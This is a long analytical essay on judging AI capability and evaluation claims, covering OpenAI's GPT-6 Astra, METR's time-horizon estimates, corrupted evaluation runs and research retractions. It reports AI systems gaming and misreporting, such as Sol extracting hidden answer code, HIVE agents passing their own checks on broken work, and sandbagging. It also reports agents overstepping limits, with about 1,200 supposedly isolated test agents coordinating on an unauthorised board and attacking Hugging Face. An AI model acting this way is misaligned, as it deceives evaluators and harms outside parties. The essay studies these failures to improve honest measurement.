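On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. This is a hard case because the announcement sounds like a confession, but customers also learn from it that Astra is the most powerful hacking model OpenAI has built. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

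The admission did have a cost. After preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI moved work on it into more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. That looks like a serious sacrifice, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the loss. Together these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers had lost time and convenience, but very little computing power. (All of these numbers are OpenAI's own.)

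OpenAI might have been tempted to make the same announcement even if Astra were an ordinary model, because it would bring publicity and protect the company from blame if someone later used Astra in an attack. But a false alarm would also have meant restricting its own researchers and selling a weaker product to most customers. The restrictions are therefore better evidence than the announcement, though neither is strong evidence of how capable Astra is. Outside testers can provide that evidence if OpenAI gives them the model with its safeguards off, so this claim is easier to check independently than the 26% figure.

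Duller admissions can be more convincing because they have little value as advertising. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", as quoted by The State of AI. OpenAI's figure on human interventions also makes its product look less impressive. But a caveat does a developer little harm when most people repeat only the headline number, and even an honest caveat doesn't make that number accurate.

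### Measures that could have disagreed

Two measures support each other only if they wouldn't both go wrong for the same reason. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures both show rapid growth in 2026, but each company used its own records and had AI grade them. Anthropic also borrowed an automation scale from Epoch AI, and OpenAI borrowed a list of the kinds of work in AI research. A flaw shared by these methods would affect both companies' figures.

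METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up adds an outside judgement but no outside data. In its summary, as reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR conceded that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked for signs of acceleration in benchmark results, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing. If better algorithms were making each chip more valuable, the price of using one should rise. No AI company sets that price alone, so it is harder to fake than a survey. But the price would also rise if more people wanted to use chatbots. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to cause a large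 acceleration.

The sources agree most on a narrower point, that AI does much of the engineering but makes few of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues found this in their two experiments. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. According to the statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat printed, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. These findings come from different data, and the people who produced them would have liked different answers. The sources don't agree on how much faster research has become, and McCandlish himself wrote that this is hard to say.

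### Forecasts and past claims

A company's past accuracy is some guide to its next claim, but only if somebody can check its earlier ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the claim that AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code. It argued that even if AI did, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. So the percentage could be accurate and still mislead people about productivity. Anthropic's June figure, more than 80% of merged code, doesn't settle whether the earlier claim was accurate unless both count the same code.

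OpenAI can point to a deadline it met, but it defined the goal and judged the result itself. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could make that forecast worth checking by publishing now which tasks the system must complete, how often, with how much help, and who will judge.

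METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the work was accelerating, which counts slightly against the suspicion that the company always exaggerates. But this is not a reason to trust the 26%, because Anthropic has different incentives when it writes a risk report.

### One operator and one MacBook

A lone researcher can make closed claims too. Kantamneni (2026), in *Recursive Verification-Surface Collapse in Self-Graded Autonomous Engineering Systems*, describes about two months of running HIVE, a group of Claude agents that writes software on a single MacBook. One agent assigns work to the others, and agents review the code and evaluate the results. Three times in more than 100 work cycles, the system passed its own checks while failing at its job.

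| Cycles | What HIVE's own checks showed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Around 42 | 1,688 tests passed and none failed | The complete program didn't build |
| 72–78 | Agents had edited real source files in seven cycles in a row | The Android version didn't build |
| 80 onwards | Nine successful builds in a row by cycle 96 | The programs built, but did almost nothing useful |

If the account is accurate, this one case is enough to show that a system can have 1,688 passing tests and still fail to build.

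The paper doesn't show how often such failures happen. "Three in 100 cycles" isn't a failure rate, because the cycles weren't independent trials. HIVE carried its memory from one cycle to the next, and its rules changed after each failure. Other people may also run similar systems without trouble and never write about it.

The case also can't establish what caused the failures. Kantamneni blames the lack of anyone who would suffer from a false claim, since the agents that check the work share a model and incentives with the agents that produce it. On this account, adding more internal checkers makes matters worse. That may be right, but the first failure has a simpler explanation, which is that nobody had included a full build in the tests. Human teams make that mistake too. Only a comparison could separate the two explanations, and Kantamneni acknowledges that there was no control group.

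One machine is enough for a rough comparison. The operator could save a copy of the system's memory and start several short runs from it in random order, some with reviewers from the same model family and some with reviewers from another. An outside build at the end of each run would show which group had passed more broken work. Results from ten runs of each kind would still apply only to HIVE, but they would provide some evidence of whether the reviewers' model family affects how much broken work gets through.

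Kantamneni's interest is not obvious, because admitting that your own system failed is embarrassing. That makes the failures easier to believe. But the failures are also the discovery being reported, and they support a theory that Kantamneni is promoting, so the theory needs more evidence than the claim that the failures happened.

*The One-Person Laboratory Should Be a First-Class Unit of Evaluation* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring more evidence for broader claims. One well-documented run could support a narrow claim about what a program did, such as "the Android build failed at cycle 79", provided that others can replay the run and the researcher discloses any manual help. A claim about a whole system or process would also need an account of human labour, abandoned attempts and budgets. Broad scientific claims, such as a law about all systems that grade themselves, would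 usually need outside corroboration. This is a position paper without peer review, and it describes its numerical thresholds as placeholders, but the order makes sense.

The lone operator does have an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI in having fewer secrets to protect. After the second failure, Kantamneni proposed that HIVE count a cycle as passed only if GitHub, an outside service, could build a public copy of the code. HIVE took 17 cycles to adopt the rule. Outsiders still can't repeat those two months, but they can check whether the public code built.

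## Reporting evaluation runs that went wrong

HIVE's false passes became public because Kantamneni chose to write about them. An operator who wants to leave a bad run out of a paper can usually find a reason, often a sound one. If a server crashes halfway through a task, or an agent comes across the answer key, the grade doesn't reflect what the system can do. A *corrupted run* is one whose result does not measure what the test's designers intended, because of a fault, a leak, a shortcut or an intervention. But the person who separates corrupted runs from valid ones can often see the scores while doing it.

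### What corrupts a run

OpenAI's playbook for evaluators lists five hazards: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. The table adds infrastructure failures and human intervention, and separates faults in the scorer from faults in the task.

| Cause | What happens | Usual effect on the score | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | A server or connection fails during the attempt | Lowers it | Run the task again under a rule fixed in advance, or count a failure |
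| Broken task | Nobody could solve the task as written | Lowers it | Remove the task for every system |
| Leaked answers | The system saw the answer in training or can look it up | Raises it | Close the leak or write new tasks, then test again |
| Scorer fault | Right answers fail or wrong ones pass | Either | Repair the scorer and regrade every run |
| Reward hacking | The system earns credit by a shortcut | Raises it | Count a failure, and also show the result with the credit left in |
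| Refusal | The system declines to do the task | Lowers it | Report the number of refusals separately |
| Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging* | The system does worse than it could, for example because it recognises a test | Lowers it | Treat the score as a lower bound |
| Human intervention | Somebody repairs, prompts or hints during the attempt | Usually raises it | Report an assisted success, not an unaided one |

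The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently included each project's complete history, with changes made after the bug report, and the model read the fixes there. The score attracted a lot of attention and fooled many people before a developer known as Xeophon spotted the leak.

Whether a refusal invalidates a run depends on what the run is meant to measure. A refusal should count as a failure if the operator wants to know what customers will get. But if the operator wants to know whether the model could help with an attack once somebody got past its safeguards, a refusal leaves that ability unmeasured.

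Sandbagging is the hardest cause to establish, because a system that hides an ability looks like one that lacks it. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still scored 99.6% or more. Its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. Suspicion alone doesn't void a run, and an evaluator who threw out every sample that showed it would have lost about half of the samples from this setting. Reporting both the score and the rate of suspicion makes Apollo's results more useful.

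### Unwelcome results that count

An agent that uses up its budget before finishing has failed under that budget. An agent that deletes its own working files has also failed, although the log may closely resemble that of a server fault. A good test of a doubtful exclusion is whether the operator would have excluded the run if the system had passed.

Dong (2026), an independent researcher, had to make this kind of decision repeatedly in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. The paper used a system called CrossAudit to test how well AI models catch faults in programs, results and data. One study used 110 faulty programs, seven of which never finished running rather than giving a wrong answer. These seven may have looked like technical glitches, but Dong kept them because they fitted the definition of a faulty program registered before testing.

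The opposite mistake is to accept a bad score when the test is at fault. In another of Dong's studies, the AI auditor raised objections to 12 of 74 items that were supposed to be free of faults. An evaluator who didn't check them would have recorded 12 false alarms. Dong's plan required reading every such objection, and eight were correct. The evaluator had made mistakes in building the items, such as labelling a quantity with the wrong unit. The other four objections were the auditor's errors.

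### How late exclusions move a score

An honest operator can still exclude runs unfairly, because people investigate results that surprise or disappoint them and seldom investigate successes.

Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a quarter of all runs had some oddity, such as a slow server or an ambiguous instruction. That makes 15 odd successes and 10 odd failures. If the operator reads only the failures and drops the odd ones, the score becomes

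*60 / 90 ≈ 66.7%.*

If the operator applies the same standard to every run, it becomes

*45 / 75 = 60%.*

Every exclusion in the first calculation has a defensible reason. The 6.7 extra points come entirely from where the operator looked.

Retries have a similar effect. If the operator instead reruns only the 10 failures among the odd runs, and the system succeeds on 60% of them, the score rises to 66%. The operator doesn't rerun the 15 odd successes, some of which might have failed the second time.

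On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer to investigate the successes. If 60 of 100 runs succeeded and the developer dropped only the 15 odd successes, the score would fall to 45 out of 85, or about 53%. Even a conscientious search can bias the score, because checking for reward hacking can only lower it and checking for crashed servers will nearly always raise it. An evaluator who checks thoroughly for one should also check thoroughly for the other.

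### Rules for leaving runs out

Four rules limit how much an interested person can change a result this way:

1. Pre-register which faults void a run, how to recognise them and how many retries each task gets.
2. Let someone who can't see the score apply the rules.
3. Publish the number of excluded runs, by cause and by system, and keep their logs.
4. Give the result with and without the exclusions.

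Dong followed the first rule by excluding two programming problems, by name, before any model attempted them. The benchmark's own solutions to both had failed its tests in Dong's setup. A rule can also cover unforeseen faults. In one of Dong's studies, an AI rater judged whether each task's instructions had left the correct answer open. Dong's theory implied that such instructions would be more common among the faults the auditor had missed than among those it had caught. The first rating showed a gap of 54.2 percentage points in the expected direction. But 42 of the 53 entries for caught faults lacked the evidence the rater needed, and it had answered "cannot tell" for each of them. A rule registered in advance voided any rating with too many such answers. After repairs and a new rating, the gap was 19.8 points.

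The second rule is easy to apply to infrastructure faults, because a reviewer can find a lost connection in a log with the final grade removed. It is harder to apply to reward hacking, because the reviewer has to know that the system got credit. The reviewer can still work without knowing which model produced the run or the running total.

The third rule matters because exclusions can be wrong. A reviewer of one of Dong's studies found that the analysis had left out a valid case, and the main result changed from 9 of 31 to 9 of 32. The difference is tiny, but nobody could have corrected it without a list of the excluded cases. An operator that doesn't count its exclusions is reporting selectively, even if each exclusion was right.

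Automatic checks can miss errors that reading the runs would reveal. In another of Dong's studies, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times. Every check passed, because each one tested only whether all the experimental conditions used the same program, and they did. The AI agent running the study noticed the mistake when it read a program that plainly lacked the fault it was supposed to have.

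### Intention to treat

Clinical researchers have a standard way of handling patients who stop following the treatment plan. Suppose 100 patients are assigned a new drug and 20 stop taking it because it makes them ill. If the researchers leave those 20 out of the analysis, the drug will look better than it is. In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, they keep all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they took the drug. Many trials also publish a *per-protocol* analysis, which covers only the patients who followed the plan.

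The equivalent of intention-to-treat in AI testing is to keep every task on the original list and count a task without a valid result as a failure. This stops the operator from dropping inconvenient tasks, but it is less neutral than in medicine. In a trial, intention-to-treat preserves the similarity between groups that random assignment creates, but a benchmark score for one system has no second group. Counting crashes as failures therefore makes the score too low. That is cautious in a sales claim, but in a test for dangerous abilities it can make the system look safer than it is. The method also doesn't correct for leaked answers, which still count as successes unless somebody removes them.

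An operator should therefore publish the figures with and without the excluded runs. If they are close, the exclusions hardly matter, but if they are far apart, the reader knows the result depends on a judgement about those runs.

### The 23 missing problems

OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. It cited "infrastructure challenges", according to an analysis by Epoch AI that The Decoder reported.

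Say that a model solved 334 of the 477 (an invented figure). The operator could report

*334 / 477 ≈ 70.0%.*

If the model would have failed all the missing problems, its score on the full set would be

*334 / 500 = 66.8%,*

and if it would have solved them all, the score would be

*(334 + 23) / 500 = 71.4%.*

The score on the full set must lie between 66.8% and 71.4%. The range is 4.6 points wide because the missing problems make up 4.6% of the set. Both ends are unlikely, because few models would solve all 23 missing problems or none of them. If the model solved eight, it would score 68.4%.

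That is still 1.6 points below the reported figure, and the missing problems could well be harder than average. A project that needs an unusual amount of memory or a complicated installation may fail on the company's machines and also be difficult to repair. Or it may fail for a reason unrelated to difficulty. A list of the 23 problems would let an outsider look up how other models did on them.

The gap matters most when somebody compares models. A rival model that solved 69% of all 500 problems might be better or worse than this one, so the fairest comparison would use the rival's results on the same 477. If OpenAI left out the same problems for both o3 and o4-mini, a comparison between those two still holds, but only for those 477 problems.

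The timing of the decision also matters. If OpenAI settled on the 477 problems before it ran either model, it couldn't have chosen them to improve the score, even unconsciously. If it dropped problems as they failed, a reader would want to know how it distinguished infrastructure failures from model failures.

### METR and the cheating models

METR's time horizons depend heavily on which successes it accepts. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long people take to complete each task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. Long tasks, of which METR has few, affect the estimate most for the strongest models.

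In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports making six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all, and restarting some when its infrastructure breaks. Language models, keyword searches and people then flag possible reward hacks. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the grades. METR doesn't say there whether the reviewers know how their decisions will affect the time-horizon estimate.

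METR also repairs its tasks. In January, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scorer contained errors (METR, 2026). It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with the new set, so the repairs applied to all 14.

A review of this kind cut the estimate for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public page in April, from roughly 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI uses this case in its playbook to argue, rightly, that evaluators should report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

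In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the problem much worse. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, one of its standard harnesses. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
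|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical task shows how the same runs can produce such different numbers. Suppose a model makes six attempts, with two honest successes, three cheats and one honest failure. Its success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if the evaluator discards them and 83% if they count as successes. If all six attempts are cheats, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and discarding them removes the task from the analysis. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

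Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as its other results predict, but a model may cheat mostly when it can't find an honest solution.

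METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement because the estimate depends too much on how well METR detects cheating and how it handles the cheating it finds. The highest value is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, which its public page caps at 16 hours. The amount of cheating may depend on the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so another evaluator could get a different rate from the same model.

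METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but the outside evaluator had to rely on the developer's numbers after its own test failed.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

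METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. If a future report finds much less cheating, later models may have improved, or they may have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators who exclude no runs for cheating should therefore describe how they checked for it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated set of tests that METR released in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks and some whose success a program can't check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged them and found none useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit. Human judges are harder to trick than an automatic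 scorer, but they must again be kept from knowing whose work they are judging.

### A blinding test that failed

Claude designed, ran and wrote up Dong's studies under Dong's direction, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed every report. Each review request included the report's claimed result. A reviewer who knows the expected answer may be too ready to agree with it, so the project tried to find out how much this affected the reviews.

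It sent a report that had passed on its sixth review back to the reviewer. The new request left out every figure and earlier verdict, and required an independent calculation first. The reviewer's result agreed with the earlier one. But the request also listed files to consult, and two of them contained the figures the reviewer was not supposed to see.

Dong writes that the agreement "establishes nothing". The reviewer had also raised six substantial problems that the earlier reviews had missed, including a count given as 71 that should have been 67. Dong describes these as a single uncontrolled case rather than as evidence that blinding works, and points out that a seventh review might have found new problems whatever the request said. Dong also admits that later attempts at blinding didn't fully work, because the reviewer could still open the report.

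Other researchers could copy this way of declaring a test void. Readers learn what the test was for, what broke it, which conclusion they must give up, and how little the remaining observations can support. The admission was easy to make, however, because none of the paper's main results depended on the test.

Dong gave up more by closing a study on a second benchmark. A software fault garbled the example tests shown to the models on all 300 tasks, and the repair introduced another fault on 26 tasks. The second run reversed six findings from the first benchmark, and a third run, with clean data, reproduced five of those reversals. A rule written before those numbers existed applied to all six together, so Dong closed the study after three runs and about $82 without quoting a result.

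Dong followed the rule, but the rule excluded five results that went against the paper's earlier findings. The paper reports this and lists as an open question whether the five should have counted. A rule fixed in advance prevents an author from choosing the convenient outcome, but it can still produce one by chance. When an operator voids a study, it should report the direction of the voided results.

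### Tests that reached outside systems

Some evaluation runs in 2026 caused problems beyond invalid scores. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

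On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

A company may disclose a breach three months late because poor monitoring kept it from noticing sooner, or because it noticed at once and kept quiet. To tell which, readers need to know when the breach happened, when the company discovered it, when it told the victim and when it told the public.

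METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research and published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main goal seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

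These findings matter for measurement as well as security. Evaluators normally treat each agent's attempt as independent, but agents that share thousands of messages are not working independently, so a success rate calculated from 1,200 of them would look far more precise than it was. METR's judgement about the motive is less certain than its counts, but if it is right, the attack also resembled reward hacking, with consequences for a company that had no part in the test.

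The inquiry gave the public an account that didn't come only from the company at fault. An outside investigator should get the original logs, including those from before the first known breach, since a company that searches only the dates it suspects will miss incidents on other dates.

An operator can disclose an incident without publishing instructions for repeating it. It should give the victim the technical details quickly and in private, and tell the public the dates, the models involved, the number of organisations and systems affected, and the name of whoever checked the account. A lone researcher whose agent reaches a stranger's server owes the same information, and may be the only person who knows it happened. The operator should also mark every score it has published from the same test setup as void or under review, including any it would prefer to keep.

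## Citing results that are unreplicated, corrected or withdrawn

When an operator marks a score as void, the copies of that score in other people's papers, articles and slides don't change. Anyone who repeats a result should therefore state its status when they checked, and seven labels cover most cases.

| Status | What it means | Who can assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Somebody has stated the result without releasing enough for an outsider to test it | Any reader |
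| Replication pending | Outsiders could test it, but none has reported doing so | Any reader who has searched, with the date of the search |
| Partly confirmed | An outsider has confirmed some of it, or a weaker version | Whoever ran the outside test |
| Failed to replicate | A fair outside test clearly disagreed with it | Whoever ran the outside test, if it met the conditions for a failed re-run |
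| Corrected | The authors or publisher changed it and stand behind the new version | The authors or publisher |
| Withdrawn | The authors, host or publisher no longer stand behind it | The authors, host or publisher |
| Retracted | A journal or publisher has formally told readers not to rely on it | The journal or publisher only |

A result can have two of these statuses at once. A corrected score is still unreplicated if no outsider has tested it, because authors can correct or withdraw their own work but can't confirm it.

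Journals also use an *expression of concern*, a public warning less severe than a retraction. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that *Science* attached one to a well-known study in which talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. The authors had found inconsistencies in their data, and say the result survives a reanalysis. Someone citing the study should mention both the warning and the reanalysis.

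### What each status does to belief

In the earlier example of a memory tool for AI agents, a reader who gave the tool a 30% chance of helping raised that estimate to 87% after one positive test. The table shows how the estimate should change next, assuming any outside test is independent of the first and has the same 80% power and 5% false-positive rate.

| What happens next | Reader's belief |
|---|---|
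| Nothing (replication pending) | 87% |
| Ten articles repeat the result | 87% |
| An outside test succeeds | 99% |
| An outside test fails | 59% |
| The author withdraws the test because of an error that invalidates it | 30% |
| The author withdraws it because nobody can vouch for the data | 30%, and other results from the same data become doubtful |
| The author withdraws it because the data included private messages used without permission | 87% |

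When one test finds that a tool helps and a single replication fails, readers should still think the tool probably helps, because this kind of test misses a real benefit more often than it shows a false one.

The reason for a withdrawal matters as much as the withdrawal. When a paper is withdrawn because of an error, its evidence is lost, but that does not show that the tool is useless. Doubtful data also removes the evidence, and it casts doubt on anything else the author built from that data. Using people's messages without permission seriously wrongs them, but it does not affect whether the measurement was right.

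Ten articles that rely on the same test provide no more evidence than one, but repetition can make the result sound more certain. One writer says that a developer "reports" a gain, the next says that researchers "found" it, and a third treats it as common knowledge. The Next Web published the mixed-harness comparison of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, then based a second article about human parity on it. It later corrected both articles.

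### A sentence for each status

Suppose a researcher called Okoro reports that the memory tool raised an agent's success rate by 8 points. A later author could cite the result in any of these ways, depending on what has happened since.

| Status | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Claimed | Okoro says that the tool added 8 points, but has released neither the code nor the runs. |
| Replication pending | Okoro measured a gain of 8 points; the code is public, and we found no outside test as of 1 December. |
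| Partly confirmed | Okoro measured a gain of 8 points, and an outside team found a gain of 3 on new tasks. |
| Failed to replicate | Okoro measured a gain of 8 points, but an outside team found no gain when it ran the same setup on 500 tasks. |
| Corrected | Okoro measured a gain of 5 points, having first reported 8 because of a scorer fault. |
| Withdrawn | Okoro withdrew a report of an 8-point gain after finding that the scorer had passed wrong answers. |
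| Retracted | The journal retracted Okoro's report of an 8-point gain because the editors could not verify the data. |

Each of these fits on one line. An author who relied on the 8 points before the retraction also has to check whether their own conclusion still holds.

### The trace that a correction leaves

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* by Oppenlaender (2026) distinguishes four ways to repair the published record. In that scheme, a withdrawal stops a paper before publication, and a correction fixes a minor flaw. A retraction leaves the paper online but warns readers not to rely on it, usually with a changed title, a watermark and an explanation. A removal takes the paper out of public view.

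The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an association of editors and publishers, has guidelines that are the closest thing to a common standard for retractions. Under these guidelines, a retraction notice should be readable by anyone, be linked to the article, and give the reason for the retraction and the name of whoever is retracting it. An editor can retract a paper even if its authors object.

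On arXiv, the public server where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, "withdrawal" applies to a paper that is already public. arXiv adds a new version containing a withdrawal notice and keeps the earlier versions available. This preserves the evidence, but someone who saved the first version will see no warning in it.

A silent edit to a web page replaces the old number and leaves no trace of it, whereas people may notice when a post is deleted. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the researchers admitted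 the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Anyone who followed a link to a deleted post would have found neither the claim nor the correction.

### How long a retracted paper survives

Even a formal retraction doesn't stop people from citing a paper. A study quoted in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) found that retraction reduced a paper's citation rate by only about 60%.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* by Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) points to hundreds of studies of the problem, across many fields. To find out which papers lose the most citations after retraction, the authors matched each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 to papers from the same year, journal and discipline with the same number of citations up to the retraction. They then counted citations for five more years.

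After retraction, the most cited papers lost the most citations, and mostly lost a larger share of them too, although the difference in share between the two most cited groups could be due to chance. Their retractions also drew more attention online. Researchers can cite a paper to warn against it, so citation counts don't measure exactly how much they believe it.

One explanation, from a model by LaCroix and colleagues that Memon and colleagues set out to test, is that people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who have already heard the claim. If few people have heard it, the news soon stops spreading, and some believers never learn of the retraction. In the model, a later retraction works better because more people care about the news by then.

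That is no reason to delay a correction. In the model, people hear a claim before they hear of its retraction, but that needn't happen if the notice is on the paper itself. If a lone researcher's preprint had forty readers, a notice on it will probably do more than an announcement on social media.

Publishers differ greatly in how often they retract. Oppenlaender counted 46,087 retractions at ten publishers. Elsevier retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers and Hindawi 320. A low rate may mean that a publisher has few bad papers or that it rarely looks for them, and readers can't tell which from the counts.

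ACM's retraction rate was a middling 5.65 per 10,000, but 98.3% of its 354 retractions came from one incident, leaving about six from all other causes. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high" and keeps removed papers in a "dark archive" that outsiders can't inspect. The absence of a retraction notice on an ACM paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is sound.

Many AI results appear only in preprints, model cards and launch posts, which no journal can retract. Readers depend on the authors to disclose corrections and withdrawals, or on outsiders who happen to have kept copies of the original.

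### A disowned paper and a model nobody could reproduce

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a preprint claiming that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover many more new materials. Prominent economists praised it. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT could not retract the paper because no journal had published it. MIT also withheld its evidence, citing student privacy.

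Readers therefore learned that the paper was withdrawn because its data were doubtful, but they couldn't check MIT's reasons. They should stop using the paper's figures, but they shouldn't conclude that AI fails to help materials scientists, because the paper provided no evidence either way.

The head of an AI company published a survey of 1,923 adults in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* about how AI affects people's confidence at work. Critics noticed several problems, including a chart whose bars didn't match their labels. The journal retracted the paper after the author refused to share the data with its editors, Retraction Watch reports. The refusal doesn't prove that the data were false, but nobody could check them, and the author had a company to promote.

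Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, released Reflection 70B in September 2024 with scores that put it among the best freely downloadable models. Outsiders who ran the released files got lower scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, so for a while nobody could be sure that the outsiders had tested the right model, and their results didn't yet count as failed replications. The following month his collaborator Sahil Chaudhary published new scores with the code and data, and explained that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated two of the mathematics results. Many people had already quoted the original scores, but readers could now find out which ones were wrong and why.

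### The figures that moved in Astra's launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, took it down and put it back up. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies saved by the Internet Archive and found that five metrics had changed by about 5:20 p.m. Some then changed again. The last column gives the values in a copy of OpenAI's post from 5 September.

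| Metric | Model | First version | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |
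| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Three of the five metrics ended where they began. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was also 83% for a time, and both Forlini and The Next Web reported that figure as current. Both were accurate when they checked, but anyone who now repeats the 83% as current will be wrong.

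The ExploitBench figures look contradictory because OpenAI used two tests with almost the same name. On the public ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built an internal version from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine dating from June to August 2026. On the internal version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol's score moved between 5.5% and 11.5%.

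OpenAI also gave two explanations for Sol's two scores. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer figure. In the footnote, it calls the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit that customers wouldn't face, which suggests that 5.5% is too low. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's if Sol scored 5.5%, and a little over three times if Sol scored 11.5%. OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote whether the limit also lowered Astra's score.

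Some of the changes made Astra look better, but the two HealthBench changes helped Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it had made the fixes so that the post would show its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. Scores do vary in this way, but that doesn't explain why the post didn't list the changes. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal, but wanted companies to state what had changed about a test whenever they revise its score.

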